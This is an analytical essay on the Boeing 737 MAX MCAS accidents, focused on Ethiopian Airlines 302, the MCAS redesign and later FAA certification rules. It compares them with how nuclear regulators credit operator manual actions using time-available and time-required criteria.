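Peter Lemme's estimate of the sensor fault rate is a hundred times lower. Using it divides every figure in the table by a hundred and makes continued flight look defensible even if a third of crews fail. But by December the FAA knew that one faulty sensor had caused MCAS to activate on two flights, one of which had crashed. Two flights are too few to show that half of crews would fail, and the FAA was examining them only because of a crash. It is still hard to see how they could support a failure rate of 1%. For the rate to be that low, the directive would have had to make crews far more reliable, and only a trial with hundreds of crews could have shown that it did.

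The next crew known to have faced the fault, four months after the directive, also crashed. If 1% of crews who faced the fault crashed, the chance that this crew would crash was 1%.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The times below are measured from when the left sensor failed, shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. They are based on the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

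| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Left sensor jumps to 74.5 degrees, 59 above the right; the captain's stick shaker starts |
| 0:12 to 0:17 | Captain tries twice to engage the autopilot, without success |
| 0:39 | A third attempt works; the autopilot stays on for 32 seconds |
| 1:16 | Flaps reach the up position; MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 1:30 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
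| 1:38 | MCAS acts again for about 7 seconds; the captain stops it by trimming nose-up for 9 seconds, back to 2.3 units |
| 1:54 | First officer suggests the cutout switches, the captain agrees, and the crew most likely sets them to cutout |
| 1:59 | MCAS commands a third movement, but the stabilizer does not move |
| 2:37 | Overspeed warning starts and continues to the end |
| 3:03 to 3:12 | First officer tries manual trim and reports that it is not working |
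| 4:27 | Two brief electric trim inputs confirm that the crew has restored electric trim |
| 4:37 | MCAS acts a fourth time, for about 5 seconds, from 2.3 to 1.0 units |
| 5:00 | Recording ends |

The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches within 40 seconds of the first MCAS command. The first officer, who was 25 and had 361 flying hours, suggested it. The captain had 8,122 hours, but only 103 on the MAX, and his last recorded simulator check was four weeks before the Lion Air accident.

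Neither accident crew re-trimmed as fast as the certification assumptions implied. The Ethiopian captain first used his trim switches 14 seconds after MCAS started, and the Lion Air captain after 11. By then, in both cases, the first MCAS command had finished and the four-second allowance for a runaway stabilizer had passed. Both captains were pulling back during that time to hold the nose up, but on the MAX pulling back did not stop MCAS.

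Before MCAS activated, the false reading had already caused a computer to calculate a minimum speed that was much too high, so the autopilot pushed the nose down to gain speed. The autopilot disconnected when the aircraft failed to climb, four seconds before the flaps reached the up position and MCAS began. The captain was already telling the first officer about flight control problems two seconds into the first MCAS command. A crew in Boeing's simulator test would have started with a normal, trimmed aircraft.

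### Why the trim wheel would not turn

When the crew cut off the motor, the stabilizer was at 2.3 units, about half its setting before the first MCAS command. The cutout switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer further but did not return it to its earlier setting. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew held an average force of 94 pounds on the column, more than the certification rules allow even for a short time.

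The remaining way to move the stabilizer was the trim wheel, which turns a long screw through cables. Air pressing on the tail resists the screw. When a pilot pulls back to hold the nose up, the raised elevator adds to the resistance against nose-up trim, so the wheel gets harder to turn as the pilot needs it more. Both loads rise with roughly the square of the airspeed. At 340 knots, about the speed at which the first officer tried the wheel, they are nearly twice their value at 250. Pilots can reduce the load by easing the pull for a moment and trimming while the nose drops, but this crew was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield.

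Reducing thrust would have helped, but the engines stayed near takeoff power for most of the flight. The false sensor reading contributed to this by making the left and right speed readings differ. Once they differed too much, the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which would otherwise have managed the thrust. The only sign was a display that kept reading "ARM" instead of changing to "N1". Both pilots called out the speed after the overspeed warning began, and either could still have pulled the thrust levers back by hand.

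Before they reversed the cutout switches, the pilots were holding a heavy column in an aircraft that was flying too fast and that they could not trim. Restoring electric trim gave them back the only quick way to relieve the force on the column, but it also restored MCAS. They would have had to hold the trim switch for 11 or 12 seconds to return the stabilizer to 4.6 units, and MCAS could not have moved it during that time. The recorder shows only two short inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer further nose-down. In 3.5 seconds, the force on the column fell from 100 pounds to 78, and the nose went from just above the horizon to nearly 8 degrees below it. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

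### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The Ethiopian investigators' probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to false sensor data, together with its "unrecoverable" activation. Flightradar24 noted that the investigators blamed MCAS alone. The NTSB and France's Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), which had both taken part in the investigation, publicly disagreed.

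Investigators from other countries normally comment on a draft before the final report is published, and the lead investigator either amends the text or attaches their comments. The NTSB published its own comments because the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022). It agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but disputed that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It held that a crew following the procedures in force at the time could have recovered. A month later, NTSB (2023) repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance and challenged several other findings.

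In comments published alongside its *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023), France's BEA criticized the crew's actions from the first seconds of the flight. It argued that the crew had not carried out the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed before MCAS first acted, and that the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot. It also cited poor coordination between the pilots, too little use of electric trim and the failure to reduce thrust.

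The Ethiopian bureau's own flight history supports much of this. The captain tried the autopilot repeatedly while the stick shaker was active. He stopped trimming while the aircraft was still far out of trim, and the crew later reversed the cutout switches, which the directive had told pilots not to do. But all of this happened within five minutes of a single sensor failure, which also produced false speed readings, ground-proximity warnings, misleading commands to the autopilot and a heavy control column. The first officer found the correct procedure in under 40 seconds, and following it left the crew with a stabilizer they could not move by hand.

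If the Ethiopian bureau is right that the crew could not have recovered, regulators should give the applicant no credit for the pilots' response to this failure. Without that credit, the failure is classified as catastrophic, and the control function cannot depend on a single sensor.

The NTSB's and BEA's view that correct actions would have worked does not by itself support Boeing's original classification of the hazard as a lesser one, because a safety assessment must estimate how many crews will take those actions. The NTSB had itself argued in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of pilots' errors. If recovery depends on trimming fully before using the cutout switches, and on reducing thrust by hand after the autothrottle has quietly stopped responding, then the assessment should list each of those actions and give evidence that ordinary crews perform them. The NTSB's position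 is therefore a reason to improve training and procedures as well as the design, while the Ethiopian finding gives less reason to improve training and procedures.

If the crew's difficulties began with the stick shaker, as the BEA argues, a trial that starts when the stabilizer moves starts too late. A realistic trial would fail the sensor at takeoff, so that the pilots have to deal with the false speeds, the autopilot and the checklists before MCAS first acts.

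## The MCAS redesign and the certification rules that followed

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and lifted its order on 18 November 2020. By then it expected less of pilots than it had in 2017. It told Boeing that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing's original classification of an MCAS malfunction had depended on the crew responding promptly. The rules that Congress and the FAA adopted afterwards are less demanding than the FAA's requirements for the redesign. Most require applicants to state and defend their assumptions about pilots, but still let applicants rely on those assumptions.

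### New limits on MCAS

The flight control computers now compare the two angle-of-attack sensors once the flaps are up. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches off MCAS and the speed trim function for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because two working sensors on opposite sides of the nose can briefly give different readings. A smaller error doesn't trigger the shutoff, so MCAS can still act somewhat too early. To reduce the effect of an unsteady sensor, the software uses the median of the two current readings and its own previous result.

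MCAS can now act only once each time the measured angle of attack rises above the threshold. The angle also has to start below the threshold once the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. In both accidents the faulty sensor was already reading high when the flaps came up, so this condition alone would probably have kept MCAS from acting. The pilots' trim switches now pause MCAS instead of resetting it. Afterwards, it can only complete what remains of the original command, at most 2.5 degrees in total.

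The software has a further limit in case MCAS still activates repeatedly, though the FAA did not expect it to be needed. The software records the stabilizer's position at the first activation and disables MCAS if the stabilizer moves too far from that position. This leaves the elevator enough authority for the pilots to hold level flight with the column alone.

During certification tests in a simulator, engineers reproduced two very unlikely faults in the processor and memory of a 737 MAX flight control computer. The faults drove the stabilizer nose-down, and the crew had to intervene in time. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the agency's Boeing oversight office found the result unacceptable, and Boeing reclassified the failures as catastrophic.

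The FAA gave the crew less credit for handling the hardware fault, which raised its hazard class to catastrophic even though the fault was as unlikely as before. The rules ban catastrophic single failures, so Boeing had to add a monitor to the design. Each flight control computer now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation. If the two differ for a total of one second, the checking computer takes over and blocks the other's commands.

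| Change | What the old design expected of pilots | What pilots may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two sensors | Notice and counter a nose-down push caused by one bad sensor | Fly with a false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds |
| One activation per high-angle event | Trim back fully after every MCAS command | Correct a single command |
| Limit on total movement | Trim or use the cutout switches before the column became too heavy | Hold the nose up with the column |
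| Mutual check between the computers | Stop a runaway caused by a computer fault in time | Take over if the autopilot disconnects |
| Working sensor-disagreement alert on every aircraft | Work out the cause from its side effects | Carry out the unreliable-airspeed checklist |
| New checklists and training | Handle a malfunction of a function they had never heard of | Remember and apply what they learned |

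Because these protections depend on working equipment, the FAA no longer lets airlines dispatch a MAX with one of its two flight control computers out of service. At power-up and after every landing, the computers also test the switches that block a faulty trim command.

MCAS can still run on a single sensor, but only when the computers detect that a broken wire or short circuit has disabled the other. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and MCAS could then make only one command. The new comparison between the sensors is meant to catch a bent or badly calibrated vane, which the electrical check misses.

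### Alerts, checklists and training

The "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which had not worked on most of the fleet, is now active on every MAX. It appears when the angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds, and it directs the crew to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. If the difference is between 5.5 and 10 degrees, MCAS shuts down without this alert, and the crew gets a caution that speed trim has failed, which requires no action.

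Boeing revised or added eight procedures. The runaway-stabilizer checklist, which used to describe continuous movement, now also covers movement that does not suit the flight conditions, so it fits MCAS, which moved the stabilizer intermittently. Boeing also made controlling airspeed with the thrust levers a memory item and added a note that the manual trim wheel is easier to turn at lower speed. Both additions address difficulties that the Ethiopian Airlines crew had.

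In March 2019, FAA pilots evaluated an early version of the new software and decided that crews would not need flight training for it. But after several more software changes, the FAA and the Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators agreed in September 2020 on ground lessons and a simulator session. Pilots practise an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabilizer, every manual trim technique (including one that takes both pilots), and a false high angle-of-attack reading on takeoff.

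Boeing still partly met its old goal of avoiding simulator training. The FAA records its advisory board's view that the session was a one-time requirement, which Boeing had proposed partly because the aircraft had been out of service for over a year. The formal training level for pilots moving from the previous 737 remained Level B, Boeing's original target.

### How the FAA tested crews this time

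The FAA made all the compliance findings on the redesign and delegated none to Boeing's staff. Its employees spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The agency also required evidence from airline pilots, who flew realistic scenarios in an engineering simulator without being told to take any particular action.

Four airline crews took part, three from the United States and one from abroad. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing selected seven scenarios based on how difficult the failures were to detect and manage. They included a sensor error of 40 degrees and computer faults that moved the stabilizer. In another, a vane broke off just after the aircraft passed the speed at which the pilot raises the nose, so the crew faced the false warnings from the start of the flight, as the accident crews had. European and Canadian specialists observed the sessions.

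This corrected the main weakness of Boeing's 2012 simulator sessions, which had moved the stabilizer without the warnings that a bad sensor produces. But four crews are a very small sample. If each flew only the minimum of four scenarios, there were 16 runs, an average of just over two crews per scenario. Even if all four crews had flown a scenario successfully, that would rule out only failure rates above 53%, with 95% confidence.

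Four crews can still reveal an error that many pilots would make. For MCAS itself, the small sample matters less than it would have in 2012, because the new design does not need a fast response from the crew. The sample size matters more for the false warnings, which the crew still has to handle.

The Technical Advisory Board provided a second check. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and the Volpe Center, and had not worked on the original certification. They found the redesign safe and compliant after Boeing and the FAA had completed 11 required actions. The board also tried repeated activations like those the accident crews had faced, and found that controlling pitch took considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switches.

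The board's simulator did not move, and its manual trim wheel did not reproduce the real forces. Boeing's figures showed that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force in the normal and operational flight envelopes. No FAA rule sets a maximum force for the trim wheel, but flying the aircraft must not require exceptional strength. Boeing measured how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up of the wheel, and FAA pilots checked the forces in flight. The FAA concluded that crews could trim by hand well enough to land safely even after the most critical failures in the safety analysis.

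The board was less reassuring on the assumptions about pilots. It thought the accidents had shown Boeing's original estimate of how often crews would mismanage the trim to be "optimistic", though the estimate might have seemed reasonable to people watching simulator sessions. The board could not verify what training airline pilots receive around the world, so it declined to say how they could be expected to interact with the equipment. That is a serious gap for an aircraft sold worldwide. The board asked international and national regulators to analyse pilot training. This item was still open when the MAX returned to service, as was the question of whether the checklist for inoperative trim should include disconnecting the autothrottle.

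### The stick shaker and a third source of data

The redesign stops one bad sensor from moving the stabilizer through MCAS, but such a sensor can still set off a false stall warning and make the airspeed readings differ. Foreign regulators suggested letting pilots silence the stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that silencing a false warning would reduce distraction, but it rejected this method.

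Six FAA pilots tried pulling the circuit breaker in 42 simulator cases. They eventually managed to pull the right one, but they could not do it with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and it took too much of their attention away from flying. One pilot had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the stick shaker and created other hazards that the crew did not detect.

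The FAA also argued that, given the hazard class of a false stick shaker, the crew did not need a way to suppress it. Its guidance requires a way to suppress a false alert that interferes with the crew's ability to fly safely. The agency had classed a false stick shaker as "major", and in its view an alert in that class did not interfere that much. It based the classification on simulator flights by FAA and Boeing pilots, the sessions with the airline crews, and the service history of the previous 737. The advisory board found no objective evidence for a higher class.

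This is better evidence than Boeing had for MCAS in 2012, but the reasoning has the same structure. The FAA chose the class because it expected crews to cope, and that class required no design change. A regulator less confident that crews would cope could reasonably decide differently. The FAA noted that other countries may set their own requirements to suit their operations and training.

When Canada and the European Union cleared the MAX to fly in January 2021, they allowed crews to pull the breaker. European regulators also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, which Boeing agreed to develop as a later upgrade.

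A third source of angle of attack can identify the sensor that is wrong. Suppose one sensor reads 5 degrees and the other 26, about the difference on Lion Air 610. With only these two readings, a computer can detect the disagreement and switch MCAS off, but it cannot determine which sensor to use for the stall warning and the airspeed correction. If a third source gives 6 degrees, the computer can reject the 26. The third value could come from another vane or from a calculation, known as synthetic angle of attack, that uses other measurements. A calculated value is useful only if its inputs do not depend on the faulty vane, so airspeed, which the 737 corrects with angle of attack, would need particular care.

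### The 2020 act

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require a safety assessment for every significant change to an existing airliner design. The applicant must consider the effects on the whole aircraft, use realistic pilot response times, update the assessment when the design changes again, and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. The act does not specify what response time is realistic or how many pilots an applicant should test.

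The disclosure rules require an applicant to tell the FAA about any system that operates critical flight controls or changes the flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The applicant must also disclose any handling characteristic that meets the rules only because software corrects it. Pilots' manuals must describe such automatic systems and explain what to do when they malfunction. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to report both MCAS and its 2016 extension, and could not have removed MCAS from the manual.

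The act also requires the FAA to review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates compliance findings on any design feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf.

This limit might not have caught MCAS. Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as hazardous in the operational envelope but only as major in the normal envelope. An applicant who is too optimistic about how pilots will respond may rank a failure too low and conclude that the limit does not apply. The act would protect against that mistake only if FAA engineers questioned the ranking.

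The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years in May 2025 and, in July 2026, allowed the company to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Such a certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, but not that the assumptions behind its design are sound.

The law bars the FAA from certifying an airliner whose application dates from 27 December 2020 or later unless the aircraft has a crew alerting system with certain functions (FAA, 2025). The law originally also covered older applications that the FAA had not approved by the end of 2022, which would have included the two remaining MAX models.

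### The 2024 rule and its circular

The FAA traces its 2024 rule on system safety assessments to advisory groups from the 1990s and a later group that finished in May 2010, two years before Boeing applied for approval of the MAX.

The rule mainly targets latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. For example, the comparison between two sensors might stop working unnoticed, and the next sensor fault would then have its full effect. Under the earlier rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one more failure could together be catastrophic. Applicants must now limit the likelihood of such combinations. They must also include the inspections required by their safety assessments in the mandatory part of the maintenance instructions.

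The rule also makes the criteria more consistent across systems, so that analysts are less likely to miss hazards that involve more than one system. That should make it easier to connect separate analyses like the three Boeing wrote for the equipment behind MCAS.

None of the changes listed in the FAA's overview sets a pilot response time or requires a trial with airline crews. The closest provision is in AC 25.1309-1B, which replaced the 1988 circular and contains guidance that the NTSB had requested in 2014 for designs with new technology. Under this guidance, applicants should identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods, and include a suitable margin of caution. This general wording covers assumptions about pilots, but an applicant could still try to justify them with expert judgement or the record of an older aircraft, as Boeing did.

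### The NTSB's seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations on assumptions about pilots. The table shows how the FAA responded when it returned the MAX to service.

| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked for | FAA response, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | For the MAX, consider how all alerts affect the pilots' response, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed | Reviewed the new safety assessment and the crews' workload |
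| A-19-11 | Do the same for all other US-certified airliners | Was still developing a plan |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to act | Gave the same answer as for A-19-11 |
| A-19-13 and A-19-14 | Develop methods to validate assumptions about pilots, then put them into rules and guidance | Would consider them in a wider plan for research and possible rule changes |
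| A-19-15 and A-19-16 | Develop standards for tools that help crews diagnose failures, then require such tools | Gave the same answer as for A-19-13 and A-19-14 |

The FAA did the most on the first recommendation, which concerned an aircraft it was already redesigning with Boeing. Progress has been slower on the others, which would affect every manufacturer. The 2024 rule addresses four older NTSB recommendations but none of these seven. The research gap that Cardosi and colleagues noted in February 2024 suggests that the methods requested in A-19-13 were not yet in place. It is unclear how many of the seven the NTSB now considers closed.

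In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broader revision of Part 25, "Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization", and later extended the comment period. The FAA describes the proposal as deregulatory and expects it to reduce the cost and time of certification while maintaining or increasing safety. The agency also said it would address some NTSB recommendations, but the proposal's summary does not list them. The requirements for applicants stay the same until the FAA issues a final rule.

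The 2020 act also required the FAA to re-examine, with foreign regulators, the rule that lets manufacturers certify new models by amending old certificates. It is unclear whether the FAA will restrict the practice. The two latest MAX models received amended certificates, so their approval still rests on that of the original 737 from 1967.

### The MAX 7 and the MAX 10

The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7, the smallest model, on 3 August 2026. It said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. Shepardson and Catchpole reported in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* that the agency had required changes to the flight control software, the crew alerting system and the engine anti-ice system.

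The FAA then certified the larger MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026). Boeing reported nearly 1,000 test flights and described the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 act. The company said the act "mandated enhanced documentation of safety assessments and human factors evaluations".

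In 2022 Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from the new standard on crew alerting, so the new rules did not apply to them in full. The exemption means that pilots who fly several MAX models can use similar alerts in all of them, which is a practical benefit. But the MAX 10 did not have to meet the requirement that would have changed its cockpit most.

Congress required safety improvements in exchange. Air Data News' *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system* describes a synthetic angle-of-attack feature, and Shepardson and Catchpole add that pilots will be able to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing calls the sensor upgrade the enhanced angle-of-attack system and plans to make it standard across the MAX family. The regulators who asked for more in 2020 have obtained much of what they wanted, including a proper way to silence the stick shaker. However, a pilot who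 misjudges the situation could silence a genuine stall warning. The case for the control is strongest if the third source of data reliably shows which warning is false.

The certification of the MAX 10 triggered two deadlines. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate for any 737 MAX without the improvements (FAA, 2025). This applies to every newly built aircraft, including models the FAA approved years ago. From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 by the end of September 2026, so the retrofit is large and may not finish until 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

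### Less reliance on the crew, or better records of it

One way to judge the reforms is by whether they protect a crew that does nothing for ten seconds after a sensor fails, like the test pilot in Boeing's 2012 simulator session. The comparison of sensors, the limits on MCAS and the check between computers all reduce reliance on pilots, because a slow response no longer turns the fault into a dive. The enhanced angle-of-attack system should also help the crew by reducing false warnings, which leaves them less to work out.

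The sensor-disagreement alert, the checklists and the simulator session make a crew more likely to handle the remaining tasks correctly after those ten seconds, but they do not protect the crew during them. Their effect also depends on how well airlines train their pilots and how much the pilots remember years later.

The 2020 act and the 2024 circular mostly document reliance on the crew, since an applicant can disclose or justify an assumption and still depend on it. Disclosure can lead to a safer design if a reviewer has the authority and the evidence to reject the assumption. The FAA rejected one when it refused to rely on a timely crew response to the computer faults, and Boeing added a monitor. The act gives reviewers more opportunities to make such decisions, but without a standard for a realistic response, the result will depend on the reviewer. The 2029 deadline is firmer because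 it requires airlines to change the aircraft regardless of assumptions about the crew.

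## Operator actions in nuclear plant safety analysis

Nuclear regulators also let designers count on people, but they usually ask for a comparison that the FAA's 1988 circular left out. The applicant has to show how long the plant can go without the operators' action and how long operators take to complete it. Regulators credit the action only if the available time is comfortably longer than the time operators need.

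### Time available and time required

US fire protection rules require nuclear plants to keep at least one set of the equipment for a safe shutdown free of fire damage. Where duplicate sets share a fire area, plants can separate them with a three-hour fire barrier, or with either a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of clear space if the area also has fire detectors and automatic suppression. Many plants rely instead on an operator who goes to the equipment and, for example, opens a valve by hand. This is likely to cost less than moving cables or building walls, but in these areas the plant's owner needs an exemption from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) contains the criteria its staff use to judge such requests.

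The time available runs from the cue, such as an alarm, to the moment when harm follows if nobody has acted. The time required covers everything the crew does from that cue onwards:

- **Detection:** the control room crew notices the cue.
- **Diagnosis:** the crew locates the fire and decides what to do.
- **Travel:** an operator collects keys, tools and protective equipment and walks to the right place.
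- **Execution:** the operator performs the action and checks that it worked.

Engineers calculate the time available to the operator from the physics of the plant. They can pessimistically assume that a fire disables everything in the area at once and that the detectors respond late. If the operator has to correct a failure caused by the fire, they start the calculation from the worst moment at which that failure could occur.

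The NRC calls an action feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show feasibility. To call the action reliable, the plant owner has to show that different crews would succeed at a high rate under varying conditions.

### ANSI/ANS-58.8

The NRC began looking for a general time criterion in the 1970s. *Item B-17*, an issue the agency identified in 1978, records that existing plants relied on operators during some transients (disturbances to normal operation). After a pipe break in some reactors, for example, operators had to manually switch the emergency cooling system from injecting water to recirculating it.

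The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) was an early edition of the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. It set time tests that a design had to pass before the safety analysis could take credit for an operator's action. If the design failed, the designer had to automate the function or redesign the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, describes the tests as simple rules for preliminary design that included conservative margins.

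The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set separate minimum intervals for diagnosis and for the operator's action, with an exception for the use of performance data. The NRC noted in NUREG-1852 that operators should in practice act correctly in less time than the standard allowed, so a somewhat slow crew could still be in time. Under the three-second autopilot convention, by contrast, most pilots were late for several faults.

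The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate, track and document time limits for manual actions. The society reaffirmed it in 2024.

### Demonstrations in the plant

Under NUREG-1852, a plant should not rely on an action until a crew has demonstrated it. Analysts first walk the route and talk through the steps with operators. At least one established crew, chosen at random, then performs the action. The control room crew responds to indications in the training simulator, and other operators do as much of the work in the plant as safety permits.

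The NRC wants the trial of an operator action to reflect ordinary working conditions. The plant's owner should not choose only from recently trained crews, gather the tools beforehand or loosen a valve that usually sticks. Operators should start from where they normally work, and the owner cannot count anyone needed to fight the fire as staff for the action. If smoke could significantly reduce visibility, the safety analysis should generally not rely on the action.

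The crew also needs instruments that will not give wrong readings together. For example, a fault in one pressure signal can corrupt a second reading that a computer calculates from it, and the two wrong values may look normal side by side.

A demonstration cannot reproduce every condition of a real fire, such as heat, smoke, a jammed door or the stress on the people involved. The owner therefore has to show that there is extra time for these conditions and for differences between crews. In 2004 an expert panel suggested that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover them. The NRC later abandoned the rule it had convened the panel to support, and kept the factor of two only as an illustration. Because there is no fixed margin, the owner and the reviewer have to judge how much extra time is enough.

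The paperwork for operator actions can be substantial. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and has attachments with photographs of the equipment and estimates of how fast smoke detectors respond.

### Operators as a backup for digital protection

A digital protection system usually has several redundant divisions. If they run the same software, one hidden defect can make them all fail, which is called a common-cause failure. An applicant can rule this out by testing only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is practical only for simple devices. The applicant can instead show that something different can do the job when the digital system fails. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) allows this backup to be a manual action.

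The applicant must use a human-factors process to validate that the operator action is feasible and reliable. The controls and displays must be unlikely to share the automatic system's defect, so the manual controls should connect downstream of the digital equipment that might fail. The controls must also be accessible to operators, work under accident conditions, and keep the plant within its limits. MCAS would have done badly on the requirement for independent displays, because its faulty sensor also corrupted the crew's instruments.

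Review guidance in NRC (2016) describes the simulator trial. Crews face a range of digital failures, including failures of their own displays, and carry out the action from the control room by following written procedures. Their mean time must be no longer than the analysts had estimated. Each crew's time, plus a margin, must also be shorter than the time available, so a good average does not make up for a slow crew. Afterwards the plant must monitor whether operators keep the skill, but it need not repeat the full trial.

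The margin between the time operators have and the time they need has been disputed here too. Commenters on the NRC's 2009 draft of this guidance asked for more help with the uncertainty in both times, and the NRC revised the text in response. The uncertainty matters because applicants may use realistic rather than pessimistic estimates of how the plant behaves, which leave less unstated extra time in the time available. The NRC allows this because it considers these software failures too unlikely to belong to the design basis, the set of accidents a plant must be built to withstand.

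### The 30-minute convention

Some regulators start from a fixed period during which safety systems should need no human help. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives this period as about 30 minutes. The figure comes from ONR's safety assessment principles, which describe it as internationally accepted good practice for power reactors. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association uses the same period. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples of suitable minimum times.

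The association counts the 30 minutes from the event that starts the accident, while under the British principles they start when the operator is made aware of it. If the first indication comes five minutes after the fault, a British plant has to stay safe for 35 minutes without operator action.

The association's rules allow earlier actions if the plant justifies them, writes procedures for them and practises them regularly in a full simulator. The ONR guide lets simpler facilities argue that the convention has little value for them. It also does not apply the convention to probabilistic or severe-accident analysis, which uses best estimates. Under the British principles, operators should be able to start a safety system but not cancel one that is acting correctly.

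A fixed period keeps a designer from claiming credit for operator actions based on an optimistic estimate of how fast people work. But for a common fault that any crew would recognize at once, an analysis that assumes nobody acts for half an hour can make the plant look less safe than it is.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a fire closes a valve and cuts off cooling water. The plant can tolerate the loss for 20 minutes from the first alarm, and an operator has to reopen the valve by hand. The owner times five crews, who take 9 to 14 minutes. The slowest crew takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to diagnose the problem, 5 to collect tools and walk to the valve, and 4 to open it and check the flow.

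The trials left out three possible delays that together add 7 minutes: 2 minutes to put on breathing apparatus, 3 for a longer route around the smoke and 2 for a stiff handwheel.

| Crew | Time in the trial | With 7 minutes added | With the trial time doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 min | 16 min | 18 min |
| B | 10 min | 17 min | 20 min |
| C | 11 min | 18 min | 22 min |
| D | 12 min | 19 min | 24 min |
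| E | 14 min | 21 min | 28 min |

Every crew finishes the trial at least 6 minutes before the limit, so the action is feasible. Adding 7 minutes for delays makes crew E a minute late. The action therefore fails if every crew must meet the limit, as the NRC requires for control-room backups to digital protection. If the owner had tested only one crew, chosen at random, and added the same 7 minutes, the action would have had a four in five chance of passing. Doubling the trial time instead is stricter in this case, because only crew A would finish within the limit.

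The owner might store the breathing apparatus beside the valve. If that saves 2 minutes, crew E finishes in 19 minutes, but has almost no margin for an unforeseen delay. A reviewer who applied the 30-minute convention would want either a valve that reopens automatically or a special justification, however fast the crews were.

### Why the method suits slow transients

A crew with 20 minutes can read a procedure, call a colleague and correct a slip. The NRC says in NUREG-1852 that the time available should be long enough for people to recover from initial errors. If surprise delays the crew by ten seconds, they lose less than 1% of their time, whereas on the 737 MAX ten seconds was enough for a full MCAS command.

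Nuclear plant operators are also easier to assess than airline pilots. A plant has a few crews, who train on the equipment they will use, and the NRC expects all of them eventually to demonstrate the more complex actions. An aircraft manufacturer cannot test the pilots of every airline that might buy its aircraft.

The time available to respond is harder to calculate for an aircraft than for a nuclear plant because it depends more on what the pilots do, for example with the thrust. Plant operators can also make an accident worse, but for many faults engineers can calculate a time limit in advance from how fast water heats up or boils away.

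Even in a plant, the method weakens as operators have less time to act. The NRC warns that its pass-or-fail criteria may not settle the matter when operators have at most tens of minutes for a complex action. Plenty of time does not guarantee a correct diagnosis either, so a margin based on crews who all understood the fault is of little use for predicting how a crew that misunderstands it will perform. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators took more than two hours to isolate a valve that had stuck open, and meanwhile they cut back the emergency cooling water.

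### Human-reliability estimates

Comparing the time an action takes with the time available shows whether a crew can finish it, but not how often crews will fail. Probabilistic risk assessment needs that failure rate to estimate how often accidents will happen, so nuclear analysts estimate the probability of human error, which the FAA considered impractical in 1988. The ONR expects such an analysis for every human action necessary for safety. For manual actions in a fire, the NRC considers it useful but "neither required nor expected".

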